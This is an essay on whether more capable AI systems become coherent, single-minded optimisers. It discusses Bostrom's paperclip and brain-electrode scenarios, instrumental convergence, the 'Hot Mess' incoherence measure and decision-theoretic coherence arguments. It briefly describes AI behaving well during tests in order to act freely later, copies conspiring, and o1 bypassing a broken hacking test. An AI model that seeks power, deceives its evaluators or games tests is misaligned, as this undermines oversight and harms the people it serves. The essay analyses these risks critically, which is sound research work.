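# Does more capable AI become more coherent? The case for and against superintelligence as a single-minded optimiser

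## The assumption and what "coherent" can mean

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is misaligned when its aims or behaviour differ from what its developers or users intended. The best-known fear about misalignment is that a superintelligence, a system much more intelligent than any person or human institution, could have the wrong goal and be able to achieve it despite human opposition. Many accounts of this fear assume that the system would be a single-minded optimiser, an agent that directs all its behaviour towards one fixed goal and pursues it as far as its abilities allow. Defenders and critics of this assumption both discuss it in terms of "coherence", but they often mean different things by the word.

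"Capability" is easier to define. It means the range and difficulty of the tasks a system can do when put to work, such as writing software, planning a delivery route or talking a customer into a purchase. What the system tends to do, and whether its actions fit together, are separate questions.

### The argument in four steps

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher at Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), questions the standard argument for expecting disaster from AI. He sets out that argument roughly as follows:

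1. Developers keep enlarging and improving AI models until some of them match the smartest humans.
2. Further improvement, by the developers or by the models themselves, leads to superintelligence.
3. A superintelligent machine will be extremely effective at reaching whatever goal its makers programmed or trained into it.
4. If that goal departs even slightly from human values the outcome is disastrous, because for a powerful enough machine extreme actions become useful steps in a great many plans.

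In the usual illustration, the owner of a paperclip company tells an AI to produce as many paperclips as possible. A weak system orders wire and adjusts the machines, and a stronger one designs a better factory. A system powerful enough to overthrow governments and cover the Earth in robotic factories does so, because that produces more paperclips. The owner never wanted this, but asked only for paperclips.

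Taking over the world is an instrumental goal here, meaning the machine seeks it because it helps achieve another goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a few instrumental goals help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The standard examples are acquiring resources and staying switched on. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) splits Bostrom's argument into the claim that certain things would be useful to almost any agent and the claim that almost any agent will pursue them. He writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. To conclude that an agent will pursue something useful no matter what, one has to add that the agent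 cares about little else. Thorstad adds that many existing arguments for this conclusion assume that artificial agents are well modelled as optimising goals, which he says may not be obvious.

Step three contains that assumption. It is partly a claim about competence, since a superintelligence would by definition be good at what it attempts. But it also assumes that the machine has one goal, that this goal stays fixed, and that nothing else in the machine works against it. Steps one and two give no reason to believe any of this. A superintelligent system could do brilliant tax work for one client and write a brilliant sonnet for the next, with no aim that carries over between jobs. It would satisfy the first two steps, but step four would not follow, because the system would have no lasting aim that world conquest would help it achieve.

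*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein also worked on, also observes that the power-seeking scenario needs a system that has the wrong objective and remains a coherent optimiser over a long horizon. Sohl-Dickstein calls the extreme case "supercoherence", meaning behaviour much more coherent than that of any human or human institution.

### Goals, utility functions and maximisers

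A goal, in ordinary speech, is an outcome that someone tries to bring about. Writers on AI risk often want something more exact and borrow it from economics. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, so that higher numbers mark preferred outcomes. An expected utility maximiser is an agent that always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. In symbols, it picks the option $a$ for which

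$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

is largest, where $o$ runs over the possible outcomes, $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of an outcome if the agent chooses $a$, and $U(o)$ is its utility.

Some invented figures illustrate this for the paperclip maximiser. If utility is the number of paperclips, and running the factory yields a million for certain, the factory's expected utility is $10^6$. An attempt at world conquest has one chance in a thousand of yielding $10^{15}$ paperclips and otherwise yields none, so its expected utility is $10^{12}$, and the maximiser attempts conquest. If paperclips beyond the first million add no utility, the factory still scores $10^6$ but conquest scores only $10^3$, so the maximiser runs the factory. The catastrophe therefore requires both a maximiser and a utility function that keeps rewarding more paperclips.

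Under many utility functions, more is always better, and then even goals that look compatible come into conflict. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Red cubes would satisfy both. But if either project might fail for lack of energy, the two people compete for energy, and therefore for nearly everything.

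Grace's main objection is that a system can push towards an outcome without maximising anything. It may tend to bring the outcome about in many circumstances and still pass up effective opportunities to get more of it. She calls such systems "pseudo-agents". Exact utility maximisation requires more computation than any physical machine could carry out, so on her account every real goal-directed system, humans included, is at best a pseudo-agent, and these systems differ in how close they come to the ideal. Her scale starts with a thermostat, followed by one with a better algorithm and one that also operates the windows. Much higher up is a system that keeps the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the surrounding culture and building a mining empire. She can also imagine a machine that tidies a house reliably using an enormous stock of "if this,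 then that" reflexes. It would have no tendency to look for strange new ways to make the house tidy, because its movements don't come from a search for tidiness.

The claim that an AI "has" a utility function is also ambiguous. In *Another argument against maximizer-centric alignment*, a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, a commenter separates two claims. The first is that expected utility maximisation approximately describes how powerful agents behave. The second is that an AI contains an explicit utility function and maximises it from the moment someone turns it on. Evidence for the first claim is not by itself evidence for the second. For example, one can predict a river's course by treating it as if it sought the lowest way to the sea, though the river contains no representation of that route.

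### Where a language model's goals would come from

Developers don't write a utility function into a language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. They train it, broadly in two stages. In the first, the model processes a vast body of text and at each point outputs probabilities for the next word or fragment of a word. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to raise the probability of what actually came next. The resulting model can continue a recipe, a legal brief or an argument between lovers, but this training gives it no particular reason to prefer that the argument be resolved. Hägele and colleagues describe a model at this stage as a dynamical system, meaning something whose next state follows from its present one, rather than an optimiser.

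The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use this stage to produce "reasoning models", which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. This stage could also introduce something like the pursuit of goals. Hägele and colleagues stress that developers have to train a model both to act as an optimiser at all and to act on what people want, and that nobody knows which property will be more robust in superhuman systems.

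Thorstad collects small examples of training going wrong in different ways. In one, researchers chose a faulty reward. They rewarded an agent for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. In another, the reward was sound, but an agent that learned to open chests with keys also acquired the goal of collecting keys. In surroundings full of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Both are misalignment, though some authors define the term by a system's goals and others by its behaviour. Thorstad points out that under a definition based on goals, even a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. Whether so small a fault matters depends a great deal on how hard, and how exclusively, the system pursues what it overvalues, which is the issue in step three and in the meaning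 of "coherent".

### Five things people call coherence

The word covers at least five properties, and an agent can have some of them without the others.

Economists and decision theorists usually use "coherent" to mean having consistent preferences. Grace's example of inconsistent preferences is an entity that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give apples a higher number than bananas, and therefore than oranges and pears, but also give pears a higher number than apples. Results called coherence theorems concern what an agent can lose by having preferences like these.

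Having a single fixed goal is a stronger property than having consistent preferences. A stamp collector with such a goal would choose his job, his holidays and his friends for what they do for the collection, and would still be doing so in thirty years. Consistent preferences do not require this. A parent may weigh children, work, sleep and music by a stable rule, which some utility function would represent, without being single-minded. It is easy to move from "its preferences are consistent" to "it wants one thing" without noticing the extra assumption.

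"Coherent" can also mean that the parts of a system work together. In a badly run firm, each department may be excellent, yet sales promises delivery dates that the factory cannot meet, and purchasing saves money on the material that the factory most needs. The same can happen within one person. A commenter under the February 2026 LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* describes someone who keeps making the same sort of commitment and abandoning it, without ever learning from the record. In that case, the conflicting parts are successive episodes in the person's own life.

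Coherence may also mean behaving the same way across runs. A kitchen scale that always reads 200 grams too high makes the same error every time, while another scale gives a different reading each time it weighs the same bag of flour. Statisticians call the repeated part of an error bias and the part that changes from run to run variance. Hägele and colleagues measure the share of a model's error that is variance, a number between 0 and 1 that they call error-incoherence. The scale that is always 200 grams too high scores 0. The score doesn't depend on the overall size of the errors, so a scale that is right on average and never more than a gram off scores 1, even though it is more accurate.

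Finally, "coherent" can mean staying on a long task. Someone renovating a house over six months has to remember in May why they put the pipes where they did in January, and must not abandon the renovation for another project. The usual measure for AI agents is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known figures.

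The LessWrong discussion of February 2026 shows how these meanings can be confused. Hägele and colleagues had reported that larger models were in several settings more incoherent than smaller ones. One commenter found the premise ridiculous because the whole industry is trying to score higher on METR's measure of coherence over longer spans of time. But the paper concerned variation between runs and the commenter was thinking of long tasks, so both could be right. One of the paper's authors conceded in the thread that the measure's name had caused much of the confusion. The author wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and that the paper had not studied how few errors a model makes or whether the errors within a single transcript resemble one another. In a later copy of the thread, under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an author reports having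 revised the accompanying blog post to specify throughout that the measure covers only the contribution of variance to error.

### How much an agent puts together, and how well

Coherence and capability don't always go together. A thermostat is highly coherent by most of the five standards, because it has one goal, its few parts work in harmony, and it responds to the same temperature in the same way every time, but it can do very little. A large company can lay a cable across an ocean even though its departments work at cross purposes and its strategy changes with its chief executive. Meeting one standard of coherence also doesn't guarantee meeting another. A novelist may stay on one book for six years while never settling whether she prefers the town or the country. A broken program that returns the same answer to every question is perfectly uniform across runs but has no aim.

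The company is the awkward case because, in one obvious sense, it coordinates far more than the thermostat does. Another commenter in the *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* thread distinguished "absolute coherence", the ability to put many things together towards some task, from "relative coherence", how well an agent's parts work together compared with what small rearrangements of the same parts could achieve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a workshop of ten people gets 90 percent of what its best arrangement would yield, and a corporation of 100,000 equally skilled people gets 20 percent. The workshop does the work of nine well-organised people and the corporation that of 20,000, so the corporation has far more absolute coherence despite having less relative coherence.

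The commenter's examples are Google and a human life. Google is probably less coherent in the relative sense now than when it had fewer than ten employees. An infant has something like five possible actions and directs them rather well at food and sleep. An adult has thousands, takes up acrobatics without fitting it to anything else, and learns the theorems in a textbook well enough to solve the exercises but not well enough to see where else they apply. Each new skill or piece of knowledge makes the adult more capable but also adds a part that could fit better with the rest, so relative coherence can fall as ability rises. It doesn't have to fall, since learning sometimes ties old knowledge together.

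This would be reassuring if relative coherence were what made an agent dangerous, but the same commenter doubts that it is. They argue that a young civilisation of orcas would be better off with nematodes, which are tiny worms, as neighbours than with humans, even if nematodes are more coherent. On that view, the orcas should worry about how much humans are able to do, however incoherently they do it.

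The question of whether more capable AI becomes more coherent therefore has to be asked separately for each of the five properties, because an answer for one doesn't settle the others. For example, a model that can work on a piece of software for a week doesn't necessarily have a goal that lasts beyond that week. A second question for each property is whether the disaster in step four requires it, or whether a powerful system with several shifting and badly coordinated aims would be dangerous enough.

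## Why the assumption is often left unstated

Calling a superintelligence a single-minded optimiser involves four claims: that it has a final goal (something it pursues for its own sake), that it has only one, that the goal never changes, and that the system pursues it as far as its abilities allow. The people who made the catastrophe argument famous argue for some of these claims and assume others.

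### What Bostrom and Yudkowsky assume

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals can be. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many different goals give an agent reason to acquire resources and stay switched on. Both theses concern agents that already have final goals. For instance, his argument about self-preservation assumes that an agent has a final goal extending some way into the future. He offers no separate argument that an intelligent machine would have such a goal.

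Bostrom does argue that the goal would tend to stay fixed. An agent that wants paperclips will probably get more of them if its future self wants them too, so it has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals. He calls this goal-content integrity and lists exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of honouring its commitments, and let others check that it has this goal, because nobody will make a deal with it otherwise. It might also delete part of its utility function if that part takes up a lot of storage and is unlikely ever to affect a decision.

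He comes closest to arguing for a single goal when he remarks that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to create than one with human-like values. His examples of simple goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the decimals of pi. The remark is plausible if a programmer has to write the goal in code, since counting is easy to program and nobody knows how to program "happiness". It is less plausible for a language model, which learns from an enormous amount of human writing. Giving such a model the sole goal of counting sand may well be harder than giving it human-like values.

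Bostrom introduces the assumption that the agent is a maximiser in a footnote. Suppose an agent's goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification. Each check is worth less than the last, but even with this modest goal, an expected utility maximiser keeps checking and acquiring the means to check as long as no other action has higher expected utility. An agent that stopped once it was sure enough would not keep acquiring resources for this reason, and Bostrom does not argue that a superintelligence would be unable to stop.

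Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) takes much the same approach. Partway through, he concludes that the first superintelligence may shape the future of life from Earth, could easily have final goals unlike any human's, and would probably have instrumental reasons to acquire resources without limit. In an extract published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. It gives helpful answers and earns money until it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. The sponsor would never have agreed to this, but Bostrom writes that the AI will do it anyway if it is what "will maximally realize" the goal. That sentence relies on all four claims, and he offers it as part of the story. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) likewise write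 of machines steering the future "in pursuit of their goals" and worry about whether those goals will match ours.

Bostrom's book does consider AI without goals. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had objected in 2012 that Google Maps plans routes better than he does without maximising anything. It scores possible routes and displays the best, and a user who dislikes the result changes a setting. One could fit a utility function to its behaviour, as to any behaviour, but the program is not driven by one. In *Superintelligence 16*, her notes for an online reading group she ran on the book, Grace observes that Bostrom seems to assume a powerful tool would be a search process, which looks through many possibilities for one that scores well. One participant took him to mean that a strong enough search more or less is a goal. Grace thinks this is closer to a definition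 than to a discovery about technology. She imagines a tool that takes in a person's plan and describes its main consequences. One could call that a search, but the tool would select its output for accuracy, regardless of the output's effect on the world.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most prominent pessimist about superintelligence, also began by taking the goal for granted. In his best-known sentence, from a 2008 essay, he warns that an AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He assumes that the AI has some other use for the atoms, but doesn't say what it is. In later essays he appeals to theorems about consistent choice. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, argues that training a system to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to behave as though it wants things. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it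 to have a tangle of strange preferences that nobody could have predicted and that almost certainly would not match ours. The starkest recent version of the catastrophe argument therefore doesn't assume that the machine has a single goal.

### Authors who state it

Joseph Carlsmith, in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), treats the pursuit of goals as a condition that a system may fail to meet. He confines his argument to systems with three properties:

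- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

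A system could be very good at designing proteins and have neither of the last two properties. Carlsmith therefore asks separately whether people will have strong incentives to build systems with all three, and he puts the probability at 80 percent, given that building them is feasible. A reader who finds that too high can substitute another number and see how the conclusion changes.

Agentic planning also requires much less than single-mindedness, because an agent may have several objectives, and they may change with the task. Carlsmith is similarly careful about power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) quotes him as saying that an agent will generally have incentives to gain power "to the extent that" it is already pursuing problematic objectives in unintended ways.

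Grace begins her outline of the basic case with the premise that any given superhuman system is likely to be goal-directed. The next steps are that the outcomes it wants will probably be about as bad for us as an empty universe, and that systems like it would be able to take control of the future. She lists three grounds for the premise: goal-directed systems are economically valuable, training may produce them unintentionally, and arguments about coherence may imply that a somewhat goal-directed system will become more so. She objects that these grounds may support different kinds of goal-directedness. A business wants a system that can work out how to pursue a given objective, but that ability is not obviously the trait that would make a machine want to control everything. She observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company in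 unforeseen ways. If maximisers cause as much damage as the catastrophe argument implies, their customers have a commercial reason to want milder systems.

She suggests that, if she is right, some AI systems might behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. They would forecast demand and make strategic plans, but they would not build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because their pattern of behaviour does not lead to that. Many of them might also care only about the near future. Someone absorbed in winning a timed game of chess gains nothing by leaving the board to gather resources that would improve their play.

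In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that existing work already answers Grace's objections or that a slightly different version of the argument for AI risk avoids them. They may be right, but readers can only judge the different version if they know what kind of goal-directedness it requires.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has since made the same complaint. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, objects to the "hidden" assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He adds that what developers see in practice has diverged from this simple model. Critics accused him of attacking a straw man, and a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *On the Adolescence of Technology* defended him. Both sides can find support in the texts, since Bostrom's story about the sponsor depends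 on the assumption, while Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect an AI to have such a simple, coherent goal.

### Definitions, models and thought experiments

One reason writers leave the premise out is that the definition of intelligence seems to contain it. Bostrom uses the word to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach goals. A superintelligence would then be extremely good at reaching goals, and readers naturally infer that it has some. But Bostrom also says that this skill can serve any goal, so having the skill doesn't imply having a goal.

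The definition also leaves unclear whether the goal must stay fixed. Bostrom allows that a highly intelligent agent could be like the philosopher Derek Parfit's imaginary man, who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that Bostrom can allow this. He uses a version of the case by another philosopher, Sharon Street, in which a woman called Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. To Petersen she looks like someone who changes her final goals twice a week, which makes her bad at reasoning about means by Bostrom's own standard of goal-content integrity. So either a superintelligence can have goals that change and conflict in this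 way, or the word "superintelligence" already implies stable goals. In the second case, anyone who predicts that developers will build a superintelligence is also predicting stable goals, and needs to give reasons for expecting them.

The assumption also goes unstated because it is conventional. Economists and AI theorists routinely model agents as maximisers. Tarsney, for example, wants to know whether power is useful for most final goals, so he needs agents that could want almost anything. He models each one as an expected utility maximiser moving through a branching tree of choices and chance events, and represents ignorance about its goals by drawing its utility function at random. He calls the maximising assumption "undeniably" substantive, but also standard in the relevant work on machine learning and AI safety. Perhaps it seems innocent because it leaves open which outcomes the agent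 prefers. Petersen notices a related habit in general theories of AI. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, and Karl Friston's "free energy" approach both take the specification of goals for granted.

A modelling assumption is acceptable as long as it is stated with the conclusion. Tarsney states his assumption that agents are maximisers, and even under it his results are mixed. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but proves that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. The prediction that agents will seek power improves for those with a good chance of near-absolute power. Reporting only that "AI agents will seek power" omits both the maximising assumption and these qualifications.

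A thought experiment can also include the premise without stating it. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, which makes it easy to imagine an agent becoming more intelligent while its goal stays the same. In the story of the sponsor, the AI has the same goal when it is being charming as when it turns to the electrodes, and only its ability has changed. Sohl-Dickstein objects that people too readily reason this way about complex systems, imagining that one part becomes infinitely powerful while the rest stays the same.

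His objection is fair, because Bostrom's graph shows only which combinations are logically possible, not which of them training would produce. Bostrom even mentions a constraint that fits poorly with the single-minded picture. A very unintelligent system may be unable to have very complex motivations, because these place demands on memory. Greater intelligence would then allow more complex motivations, though it wouldn't require them.

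### The appeal to theorems

Some writers leave the premise out because they think it has been settled mathematically. According to Tarsney, Yudkowsky argued in 2015 that agents that do not maximise expected utility expose themselves to sure losses. The argument continues that optimisation processes penalise such losses, so any sufficiently optimised agent should end up representable as an expected utility maximiser. Tarsney is sceptical of this argument.

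Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) defended a version of the idea against the AI researcher Rohin Shah. By 2022 she was stressing that a force of unknown strength may or may not be enough to cause a disaster. Her example is again the entity with circular tastes in fruit. It notices that it sometimes prefers oranges to pears and sometimes pears to oranges, so it decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas as much as pears, and prefers pears to apples. She guesses that unhelpful repairs like this are rarer than helpful ones, but says she doesn't know.

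On the related question of beliefs rather than preferences, Bostrom himself sees no strong general reason for an agent to remove every inconsistency. If an agent's beliefs break the rules of probability, a clever bookmaker can sell it a set of bets that each look good to it but together guarantee a loss. But an agent that doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, or has a policy of never betting, loses little by keeping the inconsistencies and saves the effort of removing them.

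### Competence as the only coherence needed

Many defenders would reply that the coherence their argument needs is already part of being able to do long, hard jobs. An AI that can run a company for five years has to keep track of what it is doing, notice obstacles and find ways round them, so they would see no missing premise.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of o1, an OpenAI model that took a hacking test in 2024. The server it was supposed to break into had failed to start, so the test was impossible as designed. The model found another opening in the surrounding system and started a new copy of the server with a command that printed the hidden text. Such persistence is impressive, and developers have good reason to want more of it. Tarsney describes the usual arrangement, in which a user states an objective in ordinary language, a language model plans how to reach it, and software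 carries out the plan and adjusts it in response to feedback. In her reading-group notes, Grace points out that humans may be slow and scarce compared with AI, so there may be strong pressure to remove them from decisions altogether.

Competence of this sort is enough for some dangers. Suppose a company tells an AI to maximise revenue, gives it broad access to its systems and leaves it running for years. In a similar case from Grace, the AI earns money for the company for a while, then gathers enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society. The company supplied the single goal and set no limit on it, so nobody has to show that the AI has wants of its own, and leaving out the premise does no harm.

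The mistake comes from confusing two claims that sound alike. Let $P(g,t)$ mean that a system pursues goal $g$ during task $t$. A competent agent satisfies the statement on the left, and a single-minded optimiser satisfies the one on the right:

$$\forall t\,\exists g\; P(g,t) \qquad\qquad \exists g\,\forall t\; P(g,t)$$

A system that pursues some goal in every task does not necessarily pursue the same goal in every task. The second claim implies the first, but the reverse doesn't hold. A taxi driver may be excellent at getting every passenger to their destination without trying to take them all to the same place.

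Parts of the catastrophe argument depend on an AI having a single aim that persists across time and tasks, or something close to it. An AI that behaves well in a test so that it can act freely months later must have an aim that outlasts the test. Copies of a system that conspire while doing unrelated jobs must share an aim that none of those jobs gave them. But an AI that seizes extra computers to finish tonight's calculation needs only the goal of finishing it. The claim that the catastrophe argument requires no coherence beyond competence could therefore be right about the seized computers, but it would need further support to cover the conspiracy.

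There may be an argument that capable AI will have lasting goals of its own. A participant in Grace's reading group liked the idea of AI without goals until the alignment researcher Paul Christiano persuaded them otherwise, partly by warning that people might try to write a program that doesn't pursue a goal, and fail. Training can produce behaviour that no programmer wrote, so it might also produce a lasting goal that no user assigned. But such a goal would come from how the AI was trained, and the AI's skill at assigned tasks doesn't show that it has one.

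## What consistency theorems show about goals

The case for expecting capable AI to have a utility function often begins with a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. They showed that an agent whose preferences meet four conditions behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. Yudkowsky and others add that an agent which breaks the conditions can end up paying money and getting nothing in return, and they conclude that a sufficiently capable agent will meet them. This reasoning doesn't show that such an agent will be a single-minded optimiser. An agent may be able to avoid the losses without meeting all four conditions, and an agent that does meet them could be pursuing almost anything, or nothing we would ordinarily call a goal.

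### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem is about choices between lotteries. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability, so a ticket with a one in ten chance of a bicycle is a lottery, and so is a bicycle for certain. Write $L \succeq M$ if the agent likes lottery $L$ at least as much as lottery $M$. The agent strictly prefers $L$, written $L \succ M$, if $L \succeq M$ holds and $M \succeq L$ doesn't. If both hold, it is indifferent. The four conditions, or axioms, are:

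- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, so $L \succeq M$ or $M \succeq L$.
- Transitivity: if $L \succeq M$ and $M \succeq N$, then $L \succeq N$.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. If $L \succ M$, then $pL + (1-p)N \succ pM + (1-p)N$ for every $N$ and every $p$ between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if $L \succ M \succ N$, some mixture of the best and the worst is better than $M$ and some mixture is worse. That is, there are $p$ and $q$ strictly between 0 and 1 with $pL + (1-p)N \succ M \succ qL + (1-q)N$.

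People act on continuity whenever they cross a road to get a coffee. They prefer coffee to no coffee and no coffee to death, and they accept a tiny risk of death for the coffee.

Independence is harder to follow. In a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. But the second pair of options is just the first pair with an 89 percent chance of $1 million replaced in both by an 89 percent chance of nothing. Under independence, this shared part should make no difference, so anyone who prefers the guaranteed $1 million should also prefer the 11 percent chance.

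Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives a compact statement of what follows from the axioms. If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a function $u$ that gives each outcome $\omega$ a number, such that

$$L \succeq M \iff \sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,u(\omega) \;\ge\; \sum_{\omega} M(\omega)\,u(\omega),$$

where $L(\omega)$ is the probability of $\omega$ under $L$. The two sums are expected utilities. Only the scale of $u$ is arbitrary: replacing $u$ by $au + b$, with $a$ positive, changes nothing, much as one can report the same temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The converse is also true. An expected utility maximiser satisfies all four axioms, so an agent that breaks even one of them is not an expected utility maximiser.

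Rohin Shah, who objects to the wider argument, regards the theorem as a compact way to describe choices. With ten possible outcomes, there are 45 pairs to compare and infinitely many lotteries, but ten numbers are enough to determine every choice among them. The axioms don't restrict what those numbers are or require the agent to store them.

### The money pump and Yudkowsky's inference

The theorem does not show why an agent should satisfy the axioms. The usual argument is that an agent that violates them is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay one cent to swap what it holds for something it prefers. If it starts with C, it will pay to swap C for B, B for A, and A for C, ending with what it had at the start and three cents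 less.

| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C and one cent | B | 1 cent |
| 2 | B and one cent | A | 2 cents |
| 3 | A and one cent | C | 3 cents |

After three trades, the agent holds what it started with and is three cents poorer. It would accept the same offers again, so a thousand rounds would cost it 30 dollars. Decision theorists call this a dominated strategy because another available strategy (here, refusing to trade) does better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

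Losses like this can happen without a swindler. Grace imagines an AI assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the membership to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for evening access, although the original membership cost only $5.

Yudkowsky opens *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) by asking why anyone should accept expected utility just because it appears in all the textbooks. His answer is that agents whose choices fit no utility function must be hurting themselves somewhere, as the agent in the table does. He believes that many different theorems point to this conclusion, and that no rival account of decision-making has comparable support. The argument about AI then runs as follows:

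1. If no utility function fits an agent's choices, the agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI will behave as if it were maximising expected utility.

Bales calls this argument "surprisingly simple" in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, yet it seems to imply a lot about machines that nobody has built. For the second step, Levine, like Yudkowsky in 2015, relies on selection, since competition may eliminate agents that keep losing money. Shah reports a related idea that if humans could spot an inconsistency in a superintelligence, the superintelligence could spot it too, and would fix it if that were worth the trouble.

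Yudkowsky doesn't claim that consistency determines what an agent wants, and he points out that his argument doesn't prove pineapple is a better pizza topping than mushroom. Three toppings can be ranked from best to worst in six ways, and anyone who sticks to one ranking avoids paying for a series of trades that leaves them with the topping they started with.

### Agents that leave some options unranked

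In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that the first step of the argument is false, because none of the theorems people cite for it states it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not concern losses or exploitation. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy for acting on observations is dominated unless it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution. But its proof assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it cannot show that agents must have them.

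Shah thought this was partly a dispute about words, and he replied with a small theorem. If an agent has a price for every possible swap between states of the world, and never pays on balance for a series of swaps that ends where it began, then its preferences don't run in a circle. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that an agent can avoid circular preferences without being an expected utility maximiser. Shah himself noted that an agent with a price for every swap already has complete preferences. They ended up agreeing on the mathematics but disagreeing about whether other writers had made a serious mistake.

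That leaves no proof that a capable agent needs complete preferences, and it isn't obvious that it does. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two identical piles of banknotes would make them prefer that pile. But they may still have no preference between the album and the egg with a dollar. Philosophers call this a preferential gap. Such a person can still choose, perhaps by tossing a coin, but choosing doesn't make them indifferent.

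Incomplete preferences can still be orderly. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau showed that if we drop completeness from a standard list of axioms, a set of expected utilities, rather than a single one, can represent the preferences. The set is like a committee that prefers one option to another only if every member does.

Gaps seem to allow a new kind of money pump. The agent prefers the egg with a dollar (A+) to the egg alone (A), and doesn't rank the album (B) against either. It starts with A+ and may trade it for B, since it doesn't prefer A+ to B. It may then trade B for A, since it doesn't prefer B to A. That would leave it with the egg but not the dollar, when it could have kept both.

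The agent with circular preferences in the three-cent pump wanted each trade, whereas the agent with a gap could have refused either trade without going against any preference. Thornley proposes a rule that such an agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Having given up A+ for B, the agent must now refuse A, so it keeps the album. It has lost nothing by its own standards, because it never preferred A+ to B.

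The rule never forces an agent to choose something it likes less than another available option, provided the agent knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent has turned down X and now faces Y and Z, with Y worse than X. The rule excludes Y, so the agent must take Z, which goes against its preferences if Z is worse than Y. But Z would then also be worse than X, so the agent would have given up X to reach a choice where every option was worse. An agent that foresaw this would have kept X. If the agent doesn't know which trades are coming, it can still lose, but its ignorance is enough to explain the loss.

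### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gave money-pump arguments for all four axioms in a 2022 book. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so they depend on his case for completeness. He recognises that the agent is permitted, but not required, to trade A+ for B and then B for A, and he builds a pump that the agent's preferences force it through.

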